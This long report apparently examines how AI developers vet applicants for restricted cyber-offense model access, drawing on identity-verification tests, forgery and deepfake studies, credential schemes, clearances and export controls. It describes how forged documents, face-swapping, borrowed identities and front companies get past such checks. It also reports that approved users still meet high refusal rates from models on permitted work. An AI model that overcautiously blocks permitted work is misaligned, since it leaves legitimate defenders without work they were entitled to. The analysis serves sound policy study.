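| Their own genuine document, on behalf of someone else | None |

Even an excellent selfie match can't expose a forged license that carries the forger's own photo. The check then depends on the authenticity tests and the database.

### What the US standard requires

NIST defines three identity assurance levels:

| Level | How the check works | What NIST designed it to limit |
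|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online or in person, with details compared against reliable records | Automated mass sign-ups and invented identities |
| 2 | Online or in person, with more evidence and stricter proof of who owns it | Targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents |
| 3 | At a controlled site, with a trained agent who also collects a biometric sample, such as a face image | Advanced forgery and other sophisticated attacks |

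A freelancer can reach NIST's first two levels from home. The third requires a visit to an approved site and is the only one that NIST designed to protect against advanced forgery. The online checks that OpenAI and Anthropic use for individuals rely on methods similar to those of the lower levels, but this doesn't show that they meet NIST's requirements.

The standard also limits error rates. Software that tests documents may accept at most 10 percent of fraudulent ones and reject at most 10 percent of genuine ones. A selfie match may accept at most one stranger in 10,000 and reject at most one rightful owner in 100. A liveness test must let through fewer than 7 percent of attacks. Biometric matching results for any demographic group may be at most 25 percent worse than the overall figure.

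Small error rates add up for honest applicants, who have to pass every step. Suppose the document test wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, the liveness test 5 percent and the selfie match 1 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the share who fail at least one step is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

The standard by Temoshok and colleagues covers people but not organizations, although the tiers for offensive work are open only to organizations. It also doesn't cover decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service, so even a level 3 check would not show that an applicant does security work.

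### How real products performed

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. It published the results without naming the companies, though some have since identified themselves.

Only one of the seven systems in the document tests met the thresholds for both false acceptance and false rejection, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents but accepted more than 10 percent of fraudulent ones, so a fake was more likely to pass than a real license. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar from a company in the industry, described nearly half the systems as no better than chance.

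Selfie matching worked much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test in which 1,632 volunteers took selfies on three phone models and 16 systems compared the selfies with identity documents. Ten systems met every threshold, and five met every goal. The company Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people.

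Those comparisons mostly paired people who look nothing alike, but a thief can choose a victim who looks similar. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates on that test, but the company Shufti counted 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000.

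Liveness tests fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of 12 passive systems, which require no movements from the user, met the threshold for stopping attacks. Three of the six active systems, which require them, met the threshold or the goal. One of these stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of real users.

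| System | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Document test, system 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document test, system 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Selfie match, Shufti | Under 0.01% for random strangers | Under 0.68% |
| Passive liveness test, Paravision | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Active liveness test, Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |

In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, Arun Vemury, who advises Homeland Security on biometrics, offered a reason for the gap. The US government has tested face recognition independently for decades and given companies feedback, but has done much less of this for document and liveness checks. Vemury expects those checks to improve as face recognition did. If he is right, the poor results are failures of execution. But face recognition had an advantage, because faces do not change in response to tests, whereas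 forgers can study a new document check and adapt to it.

#### Honest people on their own phones

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government, studied how often these products reject honest people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. From August 2023 to April 2024, 3,991 people photographed their ID cards and faces with their own phones, once for each of five products. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of them, three others rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 percent, and the worst rejected 53.1 percent.

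Two products, the best one and one with an average rejection rate of 14.3 percent, performed equally for all groups within the study's margin of error. A third rejected more than 21 percent of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin, compared with 15.8 percent overall. A fourth performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for others. The worst product performed poorly for everyone.

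The participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a blurred photo, as a real applicant might. That makes the rejection rates higher than they would be in practice. But Fatima and colleagues excluded people who gave up partway through, who may have had the most trouble. The study did not report false acceptance, so a product may have had a low rejection rate because its checks were lenient.

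The worked examples of vetting assumed that 2 percent of honest applicants would be refused. The best product in the GSA study rejected 10.5 percent on their first attempt at the identity check alone, before any questions about security work. At that rate, 10,500 of 100,000 honest applicants would need another attempt or a person's help.

The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a lower rejection rate of 0.7 percent for liveness and matching among 148 volunteers. It found no significant differences between demographic groups, but the test had so few participants and rejections that it could have missed fairly large ones.

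### Generated documents and faces

AI has made convincing forgeries cheap. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground service that sold AI-made images of passports and licenses for about $15 each. Its operator sold more than 10,000 before pleading guilty. NIST allows a document test to accept at most one forgery in ten. If a test accepted these images at that rate, an attacker would spend about $150 on average to pass it.

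Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on photographs of 140 forged cards and 136 images of genuine documents. At their normal settings, the models accepted 24 to 37 percent of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 0 to 82 percent of the genuine documents. When the researchers adjusted each model to accept only 1 percent of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70 percent of the genuine documents. Companies that sell identity checks can train on large private collections of real documents, and systems trained this way have done better in competitions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against building a check from a general-purpose model than against using specialist products.

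Software that looks for generated faces has similar trouble. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 generated images. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 0.6, where random guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary image compression made some detectors perform worse.

Identity checks detect face-swapping better when they ask users to move. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who used face-swapping software to impersonate someone else in 72 of them. A detector scored 0.878 when the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when they followed random instructions, such as turning their heads. The full system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8 percent) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1 percent). With so few volunteers, the true rates could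 be quite different.

One instruction, which asked volunteers to cover part of their faces with a hand, made the detector worse at catching one of the two face-swapping tools. The researchers had set up that tool to cope with hands. A test that exposes current tools may not work on later ones, so whoever runs the check has to keep changing it.

Most face-swapping tools are still not good enough for live impersonation. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 of them and found that only five worked in real time, three of which could feed their output into a live check. The review relied on the tools' own documentation, which may exaggerate, and the tools date from 2024 and early 2025. Even so, Biometric Update reported that a security company had detected 8,065 attempts to get generated images past one financial institution's liveness checks in eight months of 2025,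 a count that excludes any attempts the company missed.

### What happened when governments checked millions

In 2020, US states had to pay unemployment benefits quickly to millions of people their staff had never met. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. More than two dozen states hired the company ID.me to verify claimants' identities. Software checked most claimants, and staff interviewed the rest by video.

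The video interviews became a bottleneck. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in 2022 that average waits had exceeded four hours in 14 of the 21 states that ID.me was serving in the spring of 2021. Many of those waiting had no income. The software could handle the rush, but there were too few staff to deal with its failures. An AI developer that automates most of its checks could have the same problem after a launch.

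Nobody knows how much fraud ID.me stopped. Its chief executive claimed that fraud had cost the states $400 billion, but the committees found no sound basis for that figure. The number of people who fail a check is a poor measure of fraud because it includes honest people who gave up. ID.me also missed some thieves. One New Jersey man passed its checks with forged licenses that combined other people's details with photos of himself, sometimes in a wig, and collected benefits from California. The selfie check could not detect the forgeries because his face matched the photos.

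The GSA runs a public alternative called Login.gov. In 2023 the GSA's inspector general found that officials had told other agencies that Login.gov met level 2 of the NIST standard when it did not, partly because it had no selfie match. The GSA had billed those agencies more than $10 million. Login.gov added face matching and obtained independent certification for level 2 in 2024. In 2025 the GAO found that the tax agency, which uses ID.me, had not set measurable goals for the company's work. An AI developer that buys identity checks from a specialist could make the same mistakes, which it can avoid by testing the product itself.

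Both services now have more than 100 million accounts, although many Login.gov users have never had their identity checked. Even a million applicants to an AI developer would therefore be a small group by the industry's standards.

### Who is left out, and what everyone gives up

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to be security researchers, but many researchers hold a document that a particular service doesn't accept, or live in a country it doesn't cover. Others have changed their name or can't take a clear photo because of a disability.

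NIST has remedies for some of these people. Temoshok and colleagues recommend trained "trusted referees" who can consider other evidence when the normal check fails. They also recommend letting someone who has passed a check at the same level vouch for the applicant. Services must give people an easy way to complain and find out whether complaints lead to solutions. These remedies take staff time, and OpenAI's handling of refusals falls well short of them.

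Some security researchers could pass an identity check but don't want to take one. They publish only under an online handle, because a company has threatened to sue them or because their government punishes people who expose its surveillance. A specialist could check such a researcher's passport and tell the AI developer only that they had passed, so the developer would know that the account belonged to a real person without knowing the person's name. But the specialist would still have the name, and could lose it or have to hand it over to a court.

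Companies have already lost such data. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies such as TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's password exposed for more than a year. The password gave access to names, birth dates and images of identity documents. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. A list of people with access to offensive AI tools would be worth more to a thief than the data from either company, because each person on it may have confidential information about weaknesses in clients' systems.

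NIST's rules require services to collect only the data they need, get consent for biometric checks and publish a schedule for deleting the results. Deletion protects people's data but makes it harder to catch those who apply again under another name. To catch them, a developer has to keep earlier applicants' face data and compare each new face with all of it. NIST allows one false match per 1,000 such searches, so a million applicants could produce up to 1,000 false alarms. A person has to review each one before the service refuses anyone. That amount of work is manageable, and keeping a million people's face data on file is the bigger drawback.

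### Real people acting for someone else

Banks have the longest experience with checks of this kind. A 2024 study by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that financial-crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada, including monitoring and reporting as well as identity checks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the money criminals launder through the financial system.

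Criminals can get around identity checks by using other people's accounts. A "money mule" opens an account with a genuine passport and then moves money for someone else, usually for a fee. The bank has identified its customer correctly, but somebody else controls the account.

Companies can serve the same purpose. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be clients and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. A registration number, which Anthropic asks testing firms to give, therefore proves that a company exists but may reveal little about who controls it.

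North Korea has used stolen and borrowed identities to get its technology workers hired by foreign companies, which brings the government money and sometimes access to the companies' systems. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. The worker used a stolen American identity and an altered photo, and passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 noticed only when the worker's computer began loading malware.

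Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies using 68 stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The US Justice Department said the scheme brought in more than $17 million. In 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Many of those employers probably never ran a selfie match or a liveness test, so these cases don't show that the best products would have failed. A stolen identity is much harder to use when the applicant's face must match a genuine government record.

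Borrowed identities are harder to detect. Minh Vong, a US citizen from Maryland, applied for software jobs under his own name. In a video interview for one of them, he showed the company's chief executive his driver's license and passport. He got the job, and someone in China did the work. Vong got jobs at 13 companies this way and received more than $970,000. In a separate case, three Americans pleaded guilty in 2025 to lending their identities to such workers, and two of them had taken employers' drug tests in person on the workers' behalf. A visit to a level 3 site would not have exposed any of these people, because each of them was who they claimed to be.

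An identity check will deter many casual impostors, and an AI developer can reduce forgery further by choosing a product that did well in independent tests and adding a database lookup where one is available. A well-funded group can still keep trying until a forgery succeeds, or pay someone with a clean record to apply. Better cameras and software help detect forgeries, but the developer can catch a hired applicant only by looking into what that person does for a living and how they use the account.

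## Whether a developer can tell who is a legitimate security worker

Checking an applicant's eligibility is harder than checking their identity because there is no register of security workers. To learn what an applicant does for a living, a reviewer has to rely on employers, exam bodies, software makers and clients, each of whom knows only part of it.

### What each kind of proof shows

Applicants can offer six main kinds of evidence:

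| Proof | What it shows | Whom it misses | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A company trusts the person with its systems | Freelancers, students and people between jobs | That the applicant controls a work email address, but not what their job is |
| Certification | The person passed a test of skill | Self-taught people and those who can't afford the exam | Nearly everything, if the issuer has a public directory |
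| Credited vulnerability | The person found a flaw and somebody reported it | Testers with confidential contracts, and defenders who don't look for new flaws | That the credit exists, but not always whom it refers to |
| Public work, such as research, talks or a bug bounty profile | The person has been active in the field for some time | People whose employers forbid them to publish | That the applicant controls the page, but not how good the work is |
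| Accreditation of a testing firm | An outside body has assessed the firm | New and small firms | Nearly everything |
| Client reference or test report | Someone paid the firm for a test | New firms, and those whose clients insist on secrecy | Very little |

The evidence that software can check most easily is not always the most informative. A certificate, for example, can be looked up in seconds. To earn the OSCP, a well-known certificate in offensive security, candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another day to write a report. Passing is good evidence of skill, but attackers have skill too, and anyone who can pay may take the exam. Exam results are also not always reliable. In 2020 the accreditation body CREST opened an investigation after leaked documents from the testing firm NCC Group appeared to contain help with CREST's exams.

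A credit in the CVE catalog is better evidence of good conduct, because it usually means that the finder told the software's maker about the flaw. But the catalog covers trivial flaws in little-used programs as well as serious ones in web browsers, and some entries credit only an online handle. Credits are also becoming more common. *Policy Pulse* reported a forecast of about 66,000 new CVE entries in 2026, with AI adding to the total. An attacker who earned a credit for a minor flaw could skip all the other evidence that Anthropic requests from a small testing firm. Anthropic could prevent this by counting only credits for serious flaws, but some honest small firms would then fail to qualify.

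Public work is the most useful proof for individuals. In September 2026, for example, a filter interrupted the German blogger Sebastian van de Meer during a coding session. Van de Meer (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the evidence of security work in the application to Anthropic included a technology blog dating from 2003 and some public profiles, and that Anthropic granted access. An impostor would struggle to fake a blog with more than twenty years of posts, because web archives hold copies of old pages.

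Few people have such a long record, and a patient attacker can build a shorter one. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years improving XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that Jia Tan had hidden a backdoor in the tool. Before then, a reviewer would have seen Jia Tan as a productive open-source maintainer, and such maintainers are among the groups that Anthropic invites to apply.

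Testing firms can show that they are accredited, which lets a developer rely on another body's checks. In Britain, a new scheme from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps critical organizations hire trusted providers to simulate attacks on them. An AI developer could accept membership of such a scheme as proof that a firm does offensive work. Client references are much weaker evidence, because a redacted report leaves out the details a reviewer would need to confirm it, and a fraudster can invent clients. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the criminal group FIN7 had used a front company, Combi Security, to recruit hackers. The company's website offered penetration testing and named several of the group's victims as clients.

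#### Combining weak proofs

A developer can ask for more than one proof. Suppose there are four kinds, and that 40 percent of honest testers but only 2 percent of attackers can supply each one. If having one kind makes a person no more likely to have another, the results are:

| Rule | Honest testers who pass | Attackers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one proof | 87% | 7.8% |
| Any two proofs | 52% | 0.2% |

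Asking for a second proof stops nearly all the attackers who passed with one, but it also turns away about a third of honest testers. In practice, a tester who has one proof is more likely to have the others. A tester at a large firm may have an employer, a certificate and an accreditation, while a student has none. The "any one" rule would therefore pass fewer than 87 percent of honest testers, and most of those who failed would be people without institutional backing.

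A developer can improve these numbers by finding a new kind of proof that honest people can supply and attackers can't. For example, a bug bounty company could confirm that a hunter has reported real flaws for years without breaking the rules, even if the reports are private. That would help some of the people the current proofs miss, but not beginners who have never reported anything.

Even perfect proof of someone's occupation does not show that they are honest. In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. An occupation check that worked exactly as intended would have approved both of them.

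### What Britain's register would cover

Britain has come closest to creating a single register. In 2021 it set up the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government described as the first body of its kind in the world. The Council sets standards for the profession and awards chartered status, as other British bodies do for engineers and accountants.

A proposed change to British law shows what can happen when eligibility depends on such a register. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, even for someone who wants to report a flaw. For years, campaigners have sought a legal defense for security researchers. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* described how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast consultant, because Whittaker's research had been mistakenly linked to the 2017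 WannaCry ransomware attack. An AI developer with access to police files could easily misread such a visit as a warning sign.

Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a legal defense in December 2025, and in May 2026 the government announced that the reform would be part of a National Security Bill. A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the defense would be very narrow. The article relied on several people who had attended briefings on the proposals, so the proposed terms below may differ from the final law.

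Steelwise's *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't*, a consultancy's account of The Record's reporting, described two restrictions besides the limit to accredited British nationals. The defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems for known vulnerabilities, and researchers would have to stop on finding one, without checking whether it was exploitable. They would also have to do the work themselves rather than delegate it to a colleague or an AI assistant. The defense would not cover most of the work for which people seek access to restricted AI models.

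#### Where the figure of 300 comes from

The defense is widely said to cover about 300 of 69,600 professionals, but the 300 are only the people who hold the UK Cyber Security Council's top accreditation. *Policy Pulse* specified that the rule requires chartered status, while Steelwise described it as requiring "a UK Cyber Security Council accreditation", which might include lower grades. If so, more people would qualify.

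The 69,600 seems to be the number of people who work in Britain's security industry, which Computer Weekly put at almost 70,000. Most of them don't test systems or look for vulnerabilities. If ISC2's figure of 2 percent for security testing applied to this industry, about 1,400 of them would be testers. Even if all 300 accredited people were testers, which is unlikely, the defense would cover only about a fifth of those 1,400. Companies that sell security services probably employ more testers than that, so the real share would be lower. The comparison with 69,600 exaggerates how many people need the defense and don't get it, but the defense would still exclude most of those who need it.

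*Policy Pulse* still described the defense as a draft in late June. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that police chiefs were pressing for new powers to restrict cybercriminals. The government had planned these powers for the same bill.

In January 2025 the government rejected a broader change because the science minister, Patrick Vallance, argued that criminals could use it as a loophole. A narrow register reduces that risk by excluding nearly everyone, and a developer makes the same trade-off when it demands more proof.

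The British register is small, but it could grow over several years if accreditation brought legal protection or access to better AI models. *Policy Pulse* warned that accreditation could become "a de facto licensing requirement" for lawful research. A British register would not help a researcher in Brazil or Indonesia, however, and developers would have to decide which of many national registers to trust. A register would also leave out people who can't afford the fees or won't give their names.

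### How much a deeper check can find

The US government examines applicants for security clearances much more closely. Applicants list their homes, jobs and foreign contacts, usually for the past ten years, and investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For the highest clearances, investigators also interview people who know the applicant. About 4.2 million people had a clearance or were eligible for one in late 2019, so a government can vet far more people than the 100,000 to 200,000 who attack systems for a living.

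But it does so slowly and expensively. Checks for high-risk jobs take 82 days on average, and a top-secret investigation costs the government roughly $5,000. At that price, checking 150,000 offensive security workers once would cost $750 million, more than 30 times the yearly cost of reviewers in the earlier example of a million applications.

An AI developer would need more than money to run such a check, because many of the records are closed to private companies. A developer could give preference to people who already hold clearances, but the government restricts which companies can look them up. To get a clearance, an applicant also needs a government job or a contractor as a sponsor, and nearly always US citizenship. Relying on clearances would therefore miss most of the freelancers and foreigners whom other proofs miss. A clearance also doesn't show that someone works in security, since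 translators and accountants hold clearances too.

The clearance process also makes serious mistakes. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance when he shared classified documents on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. According to prosecutors, local police had earlier refused him a firearms permit because of remarks he made at school about weapons, and he later cited his government position as a reason to trust him with a gun. An AI developer that relied on clearances could end up trusting someone like him.

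Clearances are thus evidence that governments can examine a large population closely, but they are much weaker evidence that a private company could do the same, especially for applicants from all over the world.

### What has gone wrong in Daybreak and the CVP

The two companies' programs have failed in four ways: late reviews, wrongful refusals, approved users who remain blocked, and approvals that disappear. These failures have different causes, though people often treat them as one problem.

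#### Late reviews

In July 2026, when the CVP had one level of access, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Defense Access still has roughly that target, but Red Team reviews are taking longer than the intended two weeks, and Anthropic doesn't say how much longer. Axios reported in April that OpenAI expected it would take time to bring users into its program.

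The difference between Anthropic's two targets shows how much time extra evidence adds. Reviewers can compare a passport with a selfie in minutes, but for Red Team Access they may have to call a client or read a redacted test report. Adding reviewers could fix this failure by shortening the wait, unless the delays come mainly from evidence that remains inconclusive however long they study it.

#### Wrongful refusals

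Anthropic wrote in July that it expects "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form. The current help page for the CVP doesn't mention the form. It advises refused applicants to apply again, preferably with stronger evidence.

A new application may work well for someone who forgot a document, but it does less for someone whose evidence was good enough the first time and who needs a reviewer to reconsider the decision. OpenAI doesn't explain the checks behind its refusals, so an honest applicant may not know whether the problem was a blurred photo, an unsupported document or something in their history. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but a developer could still tell people about harmless problems, such as a blurred photo.

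Some refusals come from simple errors. Anthropic warns applicants to use the right account, choose correctly between individual and business verification, and make sure the name on each document matches. Applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, so a legitimate firm could fail because of a broken link and have to wait a week before reapplying. Anthropic could fix this by having software test the links and compare the names before it accepts the form.

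The clearest inherent failure of eligibility checks is that they can't help honest people who have nothing to submit. A student who has taught themselves to find vulnerabilities but has never reported one may look the same on paper as a criminal posing as a hobbyist. The developer must then either accept both and admit a criminal, or refuse both and exclude an honest student. It can reduce the harm by giving beginners limited access at first and more as they build a record, but it cannot tell the two apart on the first day.

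#### Approved users who are still blocked

Approval often fails to remove the blocks that led someone to apply. In an April Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's announcement that month, one verified user wrote that verification seemed to have unlocked nothing in the API or Codex. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

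These complaints can have at least four causes:

- **The access is off.** An administrator may not have switched it on, or the user may be in the wrong workspace. Clearer settings would fix this.
- **The tier doesn't cover the work.** A user with Defense Access who asks for a new exploit meets a deliberate limit. Developers can move the limit, but only by giving wider access to people they have checked less closely.
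- **The filter is wrong.** A false alarm can still stop work that the user's tier allows. Better filters should help, as they have for ordinary programmers.
- **The request is ambiguous.** OpenAI says that an approved user may meet a block if a request is too ambiguous to complete safely.

Even with better filters, a developer can't always tell whether a request is legitimate, because the same request to break into a server can be lawful during a tester's contract and a crime after it ends. A developer could ask for proof of authorization, which would leave fewer requests ambiguous but add work to every job.

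#### The August removals

On August 19, 2026, users of OpenAI's forum began reporting that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, people said they had used it for between a day and more than a month, and several said they had received no warning. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify themselves again.

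That didn't work for some users. One reported being rejected three times and then being blocked from trying again. Another wrote that they passed the outside company's identity check but OpenAI's system always recorded a failure. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been a member for more than a month described being ruled ineligible on the second check. According to the user, support staff confirmed the technical issue but said they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

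Five researchers also told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end". OpenAI had paused some model training for security reasons the same week, but SentiSense found no evidence of a connection.

OpenAI later gave a slightly different account on its help page, writing that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It apologized for the error and said it would judge new applications by its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

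That wording allows two explanations. A bug may have deleted valid approvals, in which case OpenAI falsely rejected many honest users, some of them a second time when they failed a faulty check. Or the original bug may have approved people without checking them properly, in which case OpenAI risked false acceptances for weeks before deliberately removing those people, and some of the later refusals were correct.

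Either bug is fixable, and so is the way OpenAI handled it. The company could have warned people beforehand, let them keep their access for a few days while they verified again, and had staff review anyone with contradictory results. The rule that support staff can't overrule the system protects OpenAI from attackers who talk employees into letting them in, but it also leaves an honest person with no remedy when the system is wrong.

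### What the complaints cannot measure

None of these accounts shows how often the programs fail. People who lose access have a reason to post about it, while people who pass usually don't. The forum thread has more than a dozen posts, some probably by the same people, and the user who was ruled ineligible posted the same story in both threads. If OpenAI had 5,000 individual members, the posts could fit with 20 people losing access or with 2,000. Van de Meer's success is equally weak evidence that most honest applicants get in.

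The accounts do prove that particular failures happened, and the companies have confirmed the main ones. To learn how common they are, outsiders would need figures that neither company publishes:

- how many people and organizations have applied, and how many each company has approved or refused
- how long applicants wait, including the slowest tenth
- how many refused applicants succeed later, and what they changed
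- how often approved users meet blocks on work that their tier allows
- how many approved accounts each company has closed for misuse

Outsiders could collect some of this themselves. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, advises organizations to monitor how often AI models refuse their requests. If many organizations combined their results, they could compare refusals before and after approval. They couldn't measure wrongful approvals this way, since an approved attacker won't report it.

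OpenAI already has data that could help measure its errors, because the August removals made it check many people twice. If a person's circumstances and the rules stayed the same, two opposite decisions mean that at least one was wrong. So if 10 percent of the second checks contradicted the first, the average error rate across both would be at least 5 percent. The true rate could be higher, because two matching decisions could both be wrong. OpenAI would have to leave out cases in which it had changed the requirements.

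The results of repeat applications would also help decide between the two views of vetting. If most honest people who are refused are approved once they supply a missing document, the main problem is the developer's forms and instructions. If they reapply with nothing new because they have no employer, certificate or published work, better forms won't help them.

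## What export-control compliance shows

Companies that sell chips or chemicals abroad had to vet strangers on little evidence long before AI developers did. They must decide whether a buyer is who they claim to be and will use the goods as promised, and careless sellers risk fines or prosecution. US export law also covers software and technical knowledge, and the government has tried to apply it to security tools. In 2015 it drafted a rule that would have required licenses for much ordinary security research. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models.

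### How an exporter checks a buyer

The main rules for dual-use goods, software and technology are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the US Commerce Department, administers them. Suppose a Malaysian firm orders AI servers from an American supplier. The supplier's checks have five steps:

1. **Classification.** The supplier looks up the server on BIS's list of controlled items. The item's code and the destination largely determine whether the sale needs a license. Most exports don't need one.
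2. **List screening.** Software compares the names of the buyer, the shipper and anyone else involved with several government lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive some or all controlled items. Other lists cover military buyers, people who have lost their export privileges and targets of Treasury sanctions.
3. **End-use statement.** The buyer signs a statement of what it will do with the servers and where.
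4. **Red flags.** BIS publishes warning signs, such as a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business or a shipping agent's address given as the final destination. A supplier who notices one must look into it, and the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.
5. **License.** If the sale needs a license, the supplier applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments.

A company can also "export" something without sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so a chip design company has to know the immigration status of the engineers who see its designs.

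These steps resemble the checks that AI developers run, but an exporter may sell most things to anyone who is not on any list and raises no red flag, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic block offensive security work until an applicant gives them a reason to allow it. Most honest buyers therefore have to do little to pass export screening, while every applicant to Daybreak or the CVP has to provide proof.

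### Licenses, delays and false matches

The latest licensing figures Reuters could find in August 2025 were for the 2023 fiscal year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided 37,943 applications that year, taking an average of 38 days for each, and denied 2 percent of them. At that pace, it would need about four years to review 150,000 offensive security workers once each. Smugglers rarely apply for licenses, so the low denial rate doesn't prove that nearly all buyers are honest.

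By the time of the Reuters report, thousands of applications were stuck, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Reuters' sources blamed turmoil at BIS. If they were right, mismanagement caused the delays, since BIS had previously handled a similar workload in little more than a month.

Screening also depends on current lists. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the time, the agency was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More money would help investigators find new front companies, but exporters can't screen for those companies until BIS publishes their names.

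Asking to be removed from a list takes much more effort than applying for a license. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a license application takes 29.7 minutes to prepare and a request to remove or change a listing takes 15 hours.

A person can also be harmed by being mistaken for someone on a list. The credit agency TransUnion used to sell businesses a check against the Treasury's sanctions list that compared only first and last names. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the check had matched his name with names on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2021. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in a dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that even one alert it had sold was accurate.

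Sanctioned people are so rare among car buyers that almost any match on a common name will be wrong. But TransUnion could have cleared many of the people it wrongly matched by comparing birth dates, which the Treasury's list often includes. Exporters can avoid a large share of false matches in the same way, by comparing addresses and company numbers.

Checks on nationality have also produced wrongful demands. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that, when hiring, it had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents as part of its export-control checks. The law treats those residents like citizens for this purpose, so the company did not need the passports.

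### Chips that reached barred buyers

In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in an AI chip smuggling case. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Chips went to China, although exporting them there required a license, and more than $50 million in payments came from China.

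Prosecutors say that in a related scheme, buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where no export license was needed. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and the shipping papers listed the chips as computer parts.

A supplier could have followed every step of the screening process and still sold to such a buyer, because the names were not on any list and the end-use statement was a lie. An AI developer has the same problem when a real person applies on someone else's behalf.

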